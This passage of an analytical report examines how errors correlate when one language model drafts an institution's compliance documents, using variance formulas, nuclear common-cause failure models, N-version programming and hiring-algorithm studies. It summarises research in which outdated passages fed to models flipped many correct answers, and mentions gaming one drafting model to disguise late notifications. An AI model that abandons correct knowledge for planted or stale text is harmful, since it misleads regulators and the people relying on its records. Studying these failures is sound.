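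The fault may arise when the system splits the documents into passages. Yang and colleagues point out that regulatory texts often state a rule in one place and clarify it in an appendix, and that simply splitting text by length separates the two. If the invented rule said "when the institution learns of the incident", and an appendix explained that a contractor's knowledge counts, the drafting model might receive the rule without the explanation each time, and so misread it. RegGuard is designed to prevent this by joining related passages from different parts of a document.

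A passage can also be out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They asked models each question without a document, then again with a passage containing the old guidance. When the prompt simply presented the passage, 30% of a Llama model's correct answers became wrong, as did 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the figures roughly doubled, to 66% and 75%. Institutions have good reason to include such an instruction, since they want the model to rely on their rules and not on its memory.

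The problem persisted with GPT-5.5, a better language model. It answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document, but abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given an outdated passage. Updating the model may therefore barely reduce this kind of misreading, even if the new model knows the current rule.

In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, the remedy was to state when the old rule stopped applying. They gave models the same old passage and dated the question either before or after the rule change. Dates alone made little difference. When the input also stated when the old rule stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

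This is a problem for systems that track only when a file was last changed. RegGuard checks the shared folders for new, changed and deleted files, but a superseded procedure that nobody deletes would presumably stay in the index. Someone who knows the rules has to mark it as expired. The suspicious activity guidance that US regulators later had to clarify, for example, could remain in a bank's library for years because most of it is still correct.

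### Earlier drafts as precedents

Some systems, such as Naik and colleagues' system for suspicious activity reports, also give the model earlier documents to imitate. The model can then copy an error from an earlier document into new ones, even after someone has corrected the prompt and the rule library.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied a program that answers clinicians' questions about hospital records by writing code. For each of 2,392 questions, the program retrieved the four most similar earlier questions and the code it had written for them. The more an old question resembled the new one, the more the new code resembled the old code. This helps if the old code was right, but if it was wrong, the program repeats the mistake.

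The program started with 100 stored examples. When it added nothing to them, it answered 16.9% of the questions correctly. When it stored every answer, right or wrong, accuracy fell to 13.0%. When it stored only answers that matched the known solution, accuracy rose to 38.9%. (The scores are low partly because the program used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.) When a language model chose which answers to store, without using the known solution, accuracy was 31.4%. But in a second program, which planned routes for self-driving cars, letting a language model choose did worse than adding nothing.

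The 38.9% figure is based on a reviewer who never makes a mistake, which no institution has. In practice, a system would probably treat a signed document as a good precedent. If the person who signed an incident report overlooked the wrong start date, the error would become part of an example for the next report.

Deleting the original error may not stop a model from repeating it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called error reproduction. At the invented institution, the cycle would begin when a drafting system reviews past reports, concludes that the deadline starts with the ticket and stores this as a rule. It then drafts more reports under that rule. Someone notices and deletes the rule, but the reports stay. The next time the system reviews past reports, it finds dozens that count from the ticket and derives the same rule again.

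The evidence for the full cycle is suggestive. In most of six settings, stored rules associated with poor results were more common among rules derived from work that had used other such rules. But Wang and colleagues call this an association, and harder tasks could explain it. In a direct test on 30 tasks, the success rate was 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones. Correct rules led to about five more successes. Wrong rules led to about one fewer, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence of harm. The clearest result is that, in all four settings compared, systems that discarded their derived rules after one use had higher success rates than systems that kept them, by 3 to 28 percentage points. All these tasks took place in simulated environments such as households and online shops, so the size of the effect on compliance documents is unknown.

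To remove this kind of misreading, an institution has to correct or withdraw the stored documents that contain it, along with any summaries or templates based on them. Replacing the language model would not be enough, because the new one would read the same precedents. Drafting each document afresh from the rule and the case file avoids the problem, but the institution loses whatever was good in the earlier work.

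Staff may also create precedents by asking a model to revise last year's report for this year. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) is one of the few studies to test models on long documents. It had 19 models make series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even the best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, mostly through a few severe errors. The study does not show whether a model damages different documents in the same way, but even random damage becomes a shared error if everyone copies the damaged report.

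## How does correlation change the number of wrong documents?

Correlation can widen the spread in the number of wrong documents without changing the average. Suppose each of the invented institution's 50 authors independently has a 10% chance of believing that the deadline starts with the ticket, and an author who believes this gets all 8 of their contractor reports wrong. The drafting model also has a 10% chance of misreading the rule, in which case it gets all 400 reports wrong. The 10% is made up, and real models and employees may well differ in how often they misread a rule, but using the same figure for both isolates the effect of having one author instead of 50.

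| | 50 authors | One drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong reports | 40 | 40 |
| Standard deviation | 17 | 120 |
| Chance of no wrong reports | 0.5% | 90% |
| Chance of at least 100 wrong reports | 0.1% | 10% |

At least 13 of the 50 authors must misread the rule to produce 100 wrong reports, and on average only 5 do. If one model drafts every report, a single misreading is enough. But the 50 authors almost never all read the rule correctly (0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.5%), so the institution used to have some wrong reports nearly every year. Using one model makes it more likely that a year has no wrong reports, and also more likely that it has 100 or more.

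In this example the model is exactly as likely as the staff to misread a rule, yet nine times out of ten the institution's errors disappear when it switches to the model. Managers would naturally conclude that the model reads rules better than their staff did.

A misreading also persists, so the institution does not face a new 10% risk each year. If it keeps the same drafting model for five years and nobody notices a problem, it has a 10% chance of 2,000 wrong reports and a 90% chance of none. Human authors keep their misreadings too, but some authors leave and new ones replace them.

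### The variance formula

Let *N* be the number of documents and *p* the probability that any one of them is wrong. Count each wrong document as 1 and each correct one as 0, so that the total *W* is the number of wrong documents. Each document has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and by the definition of ρ, any two documents have covariance ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The variance of a total is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. With *N* documents there are *N*(*N* − 1) such pairs, so

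$$\mathrm{Var}(W) = Np(1-p) + N(N-1)\rho\,p(1-p) = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

The part before the bracket is what the variance would be if all the errors were independent. For the 400 contractor reports it is 400 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 36, so the standard deviation is 6. The bracket, called the design effect in survey sampling, is the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance. For the drafting model ρ is 1, so the bracket is 400 and the standard deviation is 6 × √400, or 120.

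With 50 authors, ρ is 1 for two reports by the same person and 0 for two reports by different people. Each report shares its author with 7 of the other 399, so the average correlation is 7/399, or about 0.018. This makes the bracket equal to 8 and raises the standard deviation from 6 to 17. Small correlations can have a large effect because every pair of documents contributes to the variance. In a file of 10,000 documents, a ρ of 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 100.

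The same bracket gives the effective number, which is how many independent documents would have an equally variable error rate:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

The 400 reports have an effective number of 50 when 50 people write them and 1 when the model does. As *N* grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that if ρ is 0.5, for example, any number of copies of a model provide at most two independent opinions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* found this ceiling in practice, with an effective number that stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as the market grew from 5 to 40 copies of one forecasting model. In markets of ten copies, all ten were right or all ten wrong on the same question much more often than independent forecasters would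 be, much as either 0 or 400 of the invented institution's reports are wrong when the model writes them.

The effective number describes only how variable an error rate is. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges that compared the same pairs of answers. The judges were five language models, each used with two prompts. At that correlation, the effective number of independent judges is about 3.5. They warn that this does not mean 3.5 judges could replace the ten, and that the figure does not predict how accurate a majority vote would be.

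### Slips and shared misreadings

So far, every wrong report has come from a misreading. In practice, some wrong dates will be random slips, and the institution needs a way to tell these from misreadings. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem. A power plant has several backup pumps so that it stays safe if one fails, but this offers little protection if the same fault stops all of them. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), a guide from the UN's nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Most plant safety assessments completed shortly before it had found that such failures contributed significantly to the risk of reactor core damage.

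The beta-factor model is a simple way to include them. It divides a component's failures into those it has on its own and those in which every component fails together, and β is the share of failures that have the common cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt the model to AI systems. Let γ be the probability of the shared failure and *q* the probability that a component fails on its own when there is no shared failure. Then

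$$p = \gamma + (1-\gamma)q, \qquad \beta = \frac{\gamma}{p}, \qquad \rho = \beta(1-q)$$

The last equation is a shorter form of the one they give. Since *q* is usually small, ρ and β are nearly equal.

For the invented institution, suppose that every contractor report still has a 10% chance of a wrong start date, but that only a share β of this risk comes from a misreading by the drafting model. The rest comes from slips that affect one report at a time. The average is 40 wrong reports in every row of this table:

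| β | Chance that all 400 are wrong | Average number wrong otherwise | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically none | 40 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 38 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 36 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 21 | 83 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 120 |

Two of these values come from engineering. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, gives a β of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable equipment of diverse design. The IAEA guide suggests 0.1 as a presumably conservative value for a first pass. Nobody seems to have measured β for an institution's documents. It could be far higher than for pumps or electronics, because documents drafted by one model share everything except the case file.

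Even a β of 0.05 makes the standard deviation four times as large as it would be with independent errors, but the institution could not detect this from an ordinary year's results. It would usually find about 38 wrong reports instead of 40, a difference too small to notice when independent errors alone make the count vary by about 6. With a β of 0.5, it would find either about 21 wrong reports or 400, and almost never the average of 40.

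In the model, a shared cause always affects everything. The IAEA guide recommends also including cases in which only some components fail, such as two or three out of four, because leaving them out underestimates how often accidents happen. A drafting model that misreads the rule might also get some dates right, perhaps because the case file mentions the contractor's discovery prominently. Suppose it gets only 80% of the contractor reports wrong when it misreads the rule, and nobody makes any slips. The average number of wrong reports falls from 40 to 32, and the standard deviation from 120 to 96. But the chance of at least 100 wrong reports is still 10%, because a misreading still produces about 320.

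The guide advises engineers who know of a specific shared mechanism to model it explicitly instead of including it in a general factor. At the Surry nuclear plant in the United States, analysts found that steam could disable all three lines of a backup water system, even though two had motor-driven pumps and one had a turbine-driven pump. They modeled this event separately. An institution that knows of an outdated passage in its rule library could likewise count the documents that depend on that passage. It would then have to use β only for causes that nobody has identified, to avoid counting the passage twice.

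### Costs that depend on more than the average

If every wrong report costs the institution €1,000, it pays an average of €40,000 a year under either arrangement, so it can ignore correlation if it cares only about its average costs. But many costs do not rise in proportion to the number of errors.

Suppose the penalty in euros is the square of the number of wrong reports, so that ten cost €100 and a hundred cost €10,000. The average penalty is then the variance of the number of wrong reports plus the square of its average. With 50 authors it is 288 + 1,600, or €1,888. With one model it is 14,400 + 1,600, or €16,000, more than eight times as much. But a fixed fine for any year with at least one wrong report would favour the model, which would incur it in one year out of ten on average, while the 50 authors would incur it almost every year. The comparison therefore depends on how the regulator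 sets penalties, and many regulators have discretion. One might treat 400 wrong reports with a single cause as a single failure, while another might take them as proof that nobody was checking.

Suppose the compliance team can correct 80 reports a year, twice the average number of wrong ones. With 50 authors, errors rarely exceed this capacity, and an average of about 0.1 wrong reports a year would remain uncorrected. With one model, a misreading leaves 320 uncorrected, or an average of 32 a year across all years. The team may work faster with one model, since it can pull every contractor report at once instead of finding out which authors misunderstood the rule. But someone still has to establish when each contractor first noticed the incident, and that could take longer than changing the date.

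Statistics based on the reports can be wrong even if the institution never pays a penalty. Suppose a regulator uses the contractor reports to measure how long institutions take to notify it. If each of the 400 start dates were wrong by three days, at random in either direction, the errors would mostly cancel and the average would typically be off by 3/√400, or 0.15 days. But if the drafting model dates every incident from the ticket, and contractors notice incidents three days before the ticket on average, the measured delay is three days too short. Collecting more reports does not reduce this bias, because the errors are all in the same direction.

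A bias can also be hard to see in an average. An error of three days in 400 of the 10,000 reports changes the overall average by 0.12 days, too little to notice. But a regulator that compared incidents noticed by contractors with those noticed by employees would underestimate the contractors' delay by the full three days. It might conclude that the contractors report promptly and miss the delays that the rule was meant to expose.

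Correlation can also make a chance difference look like a real one. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 pairs of answers, with all ten judges voting on every pair, and tested whether the judges significantly preferred the better answers. One test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, while the other counted each pair as a single observation. In 28% of the samples from one category of questions, only the first test found a significant preference. This happened in at most 2% of the samples from two other categories, so how often the tests disagree depends heavily on the data. An institution that compares two prompts by counting wrong dates in hundreds of similar reports could also mistake chance for a real difference, because the model may interpret the rule the same way in every report it drafts from the same prompt.

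### What a single ρ conceals

The formula uses one average correlation, but ρ differs from one trigger to another. In the invented institution, ρ is 1 between any two contractor reports, while the misreading never affects the other 9,600 documents. The average correlation across all pairs of documents is about 0.036. With 10,000 documents and an average error rate of 0.4%, the formula correctly gives a standard deviation of 120. But a manager who saw only the 0.036 might think the reports' errors were almost unrelated, and would not learn that the danger lay in the contractor reports.

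An experiment with regulated chemicals found similar clusters. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list the official hazard statements for nine substances, ten times each. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed on 30 of its 70 attempts at the seven substances with more than one statement. It left out a statement on every attempt at three of them and made no mistakes on the other four. The failures clustered this way partly because the model's randomness had been set to zero, but the result still shows that a count of attempts can mislead. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective size of the whole experiment between 9, the number of substances, and 267, the number of usable attempts. When they counted substances instead of attempts, their range of estimates for the small model's overall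 failure rate widened from 34–38% to 33–56%.

Having many triggers can also reduce the spread. Suppose the 400 cases involve ten different rules with 40 reports each, and the drafting model has an independent 10% chance of misreading each rule. The average is still 40 wrong reports, but the standard deviation falls from 120 to 38. The chance of a clean year drops from 90% to 35%, and the chance of at least 100 wrong reports drops from 10% to 7%. This is probably closer to a real institution, which has many rules to follow. But the spread shrinks this much only if the misreadings are independent, and an outdated rule library or a badly designed template could cause several at once.

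Two institutions with the same ρ can face different risks. Suppose each has 400 reports, each report has a 10% chance of error, ρ is 0.47, and the standard deviation of the number of wrong reports is 83. At the first institution, there is a 5% chance that all 400 reports are wrong, and otherwise about 21 are, as in the table above. At the second, there is a 19% chance that about 210 are wrong, and otherwise none are. The first is much more likely to have every report wrong, while the second is almost four times as likely to have at least 100 wrong. As Ghanem and Al-Bander note, the correlation between pairs determines the mean and the variance but not the rest of the distribution.

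Measurements on real models suggest that estimates based on pairs can understate how often many failures happen together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models' answers to 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Three statistical models fitted to how often pairs failed together predicted between 2.1% and 2.6%. Seventeen is a small count, so the uncertainty interval is wide (3.0% to 8.1%), but even its lower end is above the predictions. These were different models answering the same problem, so the gap may be a different size when one model writes many documents. An institution that estimated its risk of a very bad year from pairs of reports could still underestimate that risk.

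An institution that has had no errors faces a harder problem, because a year without errors doesn't show how errors would cluster if they occurred. Banks have long had the same problem with borrowers who rarely default. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, considered 700 borrowers with no defaults in a year. If defaults are independent, the highest default probability consistent with this record at 95% confidence is 0.43%. With a correlation of 12%, which they took from the international rules on bank capital, the bound rises to 1.45%. (The 12% measures how closely the values of borrowers' assets move together, so it is not the same as ρ.) Correlation makes both very low and very high numbers of defaults more likely, so a year without defaults is weaker evidence that the default probability is low.

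The effect is much larger for the invented institution. Suppose someone checks all 400 contractor reports thoroughly and finds no wrong dates. If the reports were independent, this would rule out an error probability above 0.75% at 95% confidence. If 50 authors wrote them, there are only 50 separate readings of the rule, and the bound is 5.8%. If one model wrote them all, there is one reading, and the bound is 95%. The clean year shows that the current drafting model handles this rule correctly in contractor cases, but it is almost no evidence of how likely the model is to misread the next rule. The institution would need checked results from many different rules to estimate that.

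## Do separate human authors fail more independently?

The figures for the invented institution are based on the assumption that its 50 authors misread the rule independently, which is probably not true of real colleagues. In experiments, programmers who never discussed a problem still made some of the same mistakes, partly because some problems are hard for almost everyone. Separate authors' errors still seem to overlap much less than those of a single model that drafts everything.

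### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best evidence comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Engineers once hoped this would make critical programs safer. If the teams' mistakes are independent, two programs will rarely fail on the same input, so the majority will almost always be right.

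In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. All the students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs for an input differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

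Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

The published counts imply an average error correlation of only about 0.02 between two programs, even though there were ten times as many joint failures as chance predicts. When one program failed, another program picked at random failed on the same input less than 2% of the time. By the formula for the effective number, the 27 programmers were equivalent to about 18 independent ones, whereas 27 copies of one program would have been equivalent to one.

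Some pairs of programs matched much more closely than the average suggests. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. In their preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every fault shared by several programs appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't fully explain the shared faults.

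Some of these faults resemble a misread rule. One condition tests whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Only inputs of the forgotten kind trigger the failure. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. This mistake made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs. Joint failures can therefore understate how often people share a misconception, because the rest of their work differs.

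About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove unusual mistakes more readily than common ones, so the remaining faults are disproportionately shared. Something similar could happen when colleagues read each other's reports. They would probably spot a mistyped date but might well approve a misreading of the rule that they share.

Experience did not prevent shared faults, since the most experienced real-time programmer's program had several in common with other programs. Still, most participants had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, and The Shape of Code notes that later studies with human subjects found much lower error rates. The experiment also used only one small program, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply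 to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, systems in which a language model writes and tests software. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected by chance. One very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for roughly three quarters of the expected 115. The ratio of actual to expected joint failures is lower than the students', but this may be because of that program rather than because the agents were more independent.

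Comparing the programs in pairs gives a different result. Each experiment happened to produce 21 programs that failed at least once, which makes 210 pairs. Of the agents' pairs, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. None of the students' pairs did, because no two of those 21 programs failed the same number of times. Many agents made the same geometry mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. The agents' programs failed less often on average (387 times in a million, against about 700 for the students). This is only one task, and the students wrote their programs in the 1980s, but it is the most direct comparison of people and language models here. It probably understates the contrast between human authors and a single drafting model, since the agents used many different models.

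### Hard cases and shared instructions

People who work separately can fail together without influencing each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this with a quantity θ(*x*), the share of all the programmers who might have done the job whose program would fail on input *x*. An easy input has a θ near 0 and a hard one has a high θ. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both fail on a given input is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

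$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the square of the average failure rate, which is the probability that both fail if failures are independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee think this is unlikely in most applications.

They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks one condition at random for both coins, each lands tails half the time. If the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of throws, but the true figure is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2, or 26%. The coins don't affect each other, but if the first lands tails, the condition is more likely to be the one that favours tails.

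Setting this formula equal to the earlier one for two documents gives ρ = Var(θ)/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the average failure rate. The correlation between separate authors therefore depends on how much rules vary in difficulty, and can be large even if authors rarely make mistakes.

Suppose that one rule in five is badly worded and 42% of authors misread it, while only 2% misread any of the others. An author's average chance of misreading a rule is still 10%, but the correlation between two authors is now 0.28. If nobody knows whether the invented institution's deadline rule is one of the hard ones, the number of wrong contractor reports behaves like this:

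| | 50 authors, rules equally hard | 50 authors, some rules harder | One drafting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number wrong | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Standard deviation | 17 | 66 | 120 |
| Chance of none wrong | 0.5% | 29% | 90% |
| Chance of at least 100 wrong | 0.1% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of all 400 wrong | practically none | practically none | 10% |

The last column shows the results if the same rules are hard for the model and for people, to the same degree. The 50 authors are then twice as likely as the model to produce 100 or more wrong reports, so part of the model's apparent disadvantage came from assuming that people's errors were independent. The worst cases still differ. On a hard rule, about 21 authors get their reports wrong and 29 get them right, so the files contain two conflicting ways of counting the deadline, which a manager or regulator could notice. If the model misreads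 the rule, all 400 reports contain the same error and the files show no such conflict.

Voting among authors also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, programs fail on 0.02% of inputs on average, and some inputs are harder than others. A majority vote of five programs makes failures about a hundred times rarer. If the programs failed independently, the vote would make failures more than 100,000 times rarer. A vote also cannot correct a misreading that most authors share.

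Having separate human authors protects an institution only to the extent that they interpret the rules for themselves. Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that they do, but employees often learn a rule from the same manual or trainer, which further correlates their errors. Suppose all 50 authors learn the deadline rule in one training session, the trainer has a 10% chance of misreading it, and everyone believes the trainer. The institution then has a 10% chance of 400 wrong reports, as it would with one drafting model. If ten of the authors read the rule for themselves, a mistake by the trainer makes about 320 reports wrong, and most of the other 80 show the right date.

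Shared templates can have the same effect. A form that leads a drafting model to count from the ticket date may lead fifty people to do the same, whatever their training.

Knight and Leveson's experiment can't show how large such effects are because it had no comparison group with different instructions. All the students received the same specification and the same 15 worked examples, and when a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. People often suggest that the common specification caused many of the shared mistakes, but The Shape of Code reports no known published study that tests this. Knight and Leveson doubted this explanation because they had already corrected the specification after an earlier experiment and thought that none of the shared faults came from ambiguous wording.

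### What doctors leave out

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) compared physicians with a model that drafts discharge notes for the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians each wrote notes by hand for the same 50 past cases, and the model drafted one note for each case. An audit found that six of the model's 50 drafts left something out.

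Song and colleagues then looked for the missing items in the doctors' handwritten notes on those six cases. Of the 36 notes, 21 (58%) omitted the same item as the model's draft. On average, 3.5 of the six doctors per case made the same omission as the model without having seen its draft.

This suggests that the model and the doctors easily miss the same things. Song and colleagues suggest, more mildly, that the items were not prominent or critical to safety, so some doctors may have left them out on purpose. But when the law prescribes a document's contents, leaving out a required item makes the document incomplete, even if the author thought the item unimportant.

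The model may also have learned the omissions from the department's doctors. Song and colleagues built it on Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, and tuned it on 592 of the department's cases so that its notes would resemble the physicians'. The model could also spread these omissions to every note. In the six cases, 15 of the 36 handwritten notes contained the item, but if six doctors signed the model's drafts unchanged, all 36 notes would lack it.

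The 58% alone doesn't give a correlation, which also depends on how often the doctors left out items that the model included. They may well have done so often. Independent physicians who graded the notes without knowing who wrote them gave the drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness and the handwritten notes 4.03. The hospital might therefore lose fewer facts overall by using the model. But six cases are very few, and all come from one department.

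### Two firms and one algorithm

Losing people's separate judgments can be harmful even if the AI model that replaces them is more accurate. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 model of hiring, two firms both choose the more accurate shared algorithm and end up worse off together.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Three people apply, one of them excellent and the other two equally mediocre. Each firm's own ranking puts the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm puts that candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the person it ranks highest among those still available. These are a firm's chances of getting the excellent candidate:

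| | The other firm ranks for itself | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm ranks for itself | 41.25% | 38% |
| The firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

Each firm improves its chances by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it, and each has a 40% chance instead of the 41.25% it would have if both ranked for themselves.

The loss comes from the firm that chooses second. If the first firm used the algorithm and hired a mediocre candidate, the algorithm's second choice is the excellent candidate only half the time, while the second firm's own ranking of the two remaining candidates would pick the excellent one 65% of the time. According to Hedden and Raghavan, the 2021 proof shows that, under plausible assumptions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose and that would leave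 them collectively worse off.

Much of this does not apply to compliance documents, because institutions don't use them to compete for candidates. If one hospital's scribe writes a correct note, no other hospital has to settle for a worse one. So if two institutions replace their authors with a more accurate drafting model, both will have fewer wrong documents on average. If the model had a 6% chance of misreading the deadline rule instead of the authors' 10%, the invented institution's average would fall from 40 wrong reports to 24.

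The loss of a second judgment does carry over wherever someone relies on two documents to check each other. Suppose a payment between two banks looks suspicious to both, and each files a report. An investigator who reads both reports would normally learn something from their agreement. If the same model drafted both and misunderstood this kind of payment, the second report adds almost nothing. The same thing can happen inside one institution, for example when an internal auditor uses a model to prepare an audit of incident reports that the same model drafted.

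### Four million job applications

Hiring also provides the largest set of real decisions from systems with a common supplier. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. These were not language models and produced no text. They classified each applicant as recommended or not recommended.

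On average, the models did not recommend the applicant in 42% of cases. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because employers rarely look further at such applicants. If each decision were an independent 42% chance of rejection, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 0.02% of people who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. Bommasani and colleagues use a more careful baseline, based on each position's rejection rate, and the observed rate of rejection from every position was higher than that baseline for every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people, but over 500,000 people applied to more than one.

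Some employers used the same model, but few people applied to two employers that shared one. Most of the excess therefore came from different models that used the same information. A candidate's game results stayed on file for 330 days, and different employers' models could weigh them similarly. For compliance documents, this suggests that separate prompts or models may not produce independent errors if they all depend on one faulty summary of the case.

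The models sometimes disagreed. When the researchers had the vendor run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people with usable results. In a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

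For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rejection rates were close to what independent decisions would produce. Among applicants with two applications, 58.2% heard from neither company, compared with an expected 57.7%. Among those with 15 applications, 1.9% heard from none, compared with an expected 1.6%. Some of the companies probably used screening software too, but not all from the same vendor.

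The experiment is weak evidence that human recruiters judge independently and algorithms do not, because its designers made the applications equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and recruiters who never speak to each other would reject many of the same weak candidates. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the experiment removed most of the variance in difficulty, so its results should look independent whoever made the decisions. The vendor's applicants were real people who differed from each other, but Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of their ability, so they could not tell how many of the repeated rejections were errors.

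Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a smaller study that compared three models and two dermatologists on the same 656 images of skin lesions. The models were all correct or all wrong more often than chance would predict on darker skin, and slightly less often on light skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference between skin tones. Two doctors are too few to establish how independent dermatologists are, but the result suggests that some conditions can make models fail together without doing the same to people.

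### The critics' case

Hedden and Raghavan think that opponents of shared algorithms compare them with an unrealistically good alternative. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier assumptions.) People share a culture, biases and sources of information, so their errors are correlated too. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. The objection applies equally to false records, and Knight and Leveson's findings about programmers support it. To know what it gives up by adopting a drafting model, an institution has to compare the model with its actual staff, who may all have learned the rule from one manual.

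Hedden and Raghavan's argument from competition is less convincing for compliance documents. If every firm relies on one algorithm, a firm that finds good candidates the algorithm overlooks gains an advantage, so firms have a reason to look for new information. They cite a proof that when firms can choose between shared and separate rankings, the overall result is at least half as good as the best possible one. But a bank gains little by discovering that everyone's drafting model misreads a rule. It can correct its own reports, but may then have to tell the regulator about the old ones.

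Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a shared algorithm can combine many people's opinions. In their simulations, firms that all used the average of everyone's estimates hired better people than firms that each used their own estimate, and both did better than firms that shared one ordinary estimate. A similar approach could work for compliance documents. Before the invented institution replaced its 50 authors, it could ask each of them when the deadline starts and investigate any disagreement. If five gave the ticket date, the institution would know which passage of the prompt needed care. Hedden and Raghavan concede that collecting everyone's judgment may defeat the purpose of automating the work. But collecting 50 short answers would probably be worthwhile for a rule that affects 400 reports a year.

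A single system can also be easier to manipulate. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model in which candidates gain most from raising their scores without becoming better workers when they have only one evaluation to prepare for. They reply that a firm can weaken this incentive by averaging several evaluations, but an institution with one drafting model has nothing to average. An employee who wants a late notification to look timely needs to learn only how that model processes a ticket, whereas 50 authors might each ask different questions.

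Hedden and Raghavan find an objection about learning perhaps the most compelling. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options and see results only for the option they choose. If the better option has bad luck at first, everyone who shares those results may abandon it. Separate groups that keep their own records would all make this mistake only if each group were unlucky. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, a population that shares all its results is more likely to fail to identify the better option. They add that this matters less in practice because online platforms deliberately experiment and people's tastes vary enough that some keep trying the alternative.

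Neither remedy is readily available for official records. Fifty authors who read a rule differently introduce some variety without intending to, but an institution that has replaced them with one model can hardly restore that variety by deliberately applying different readings of the law to different incidents.

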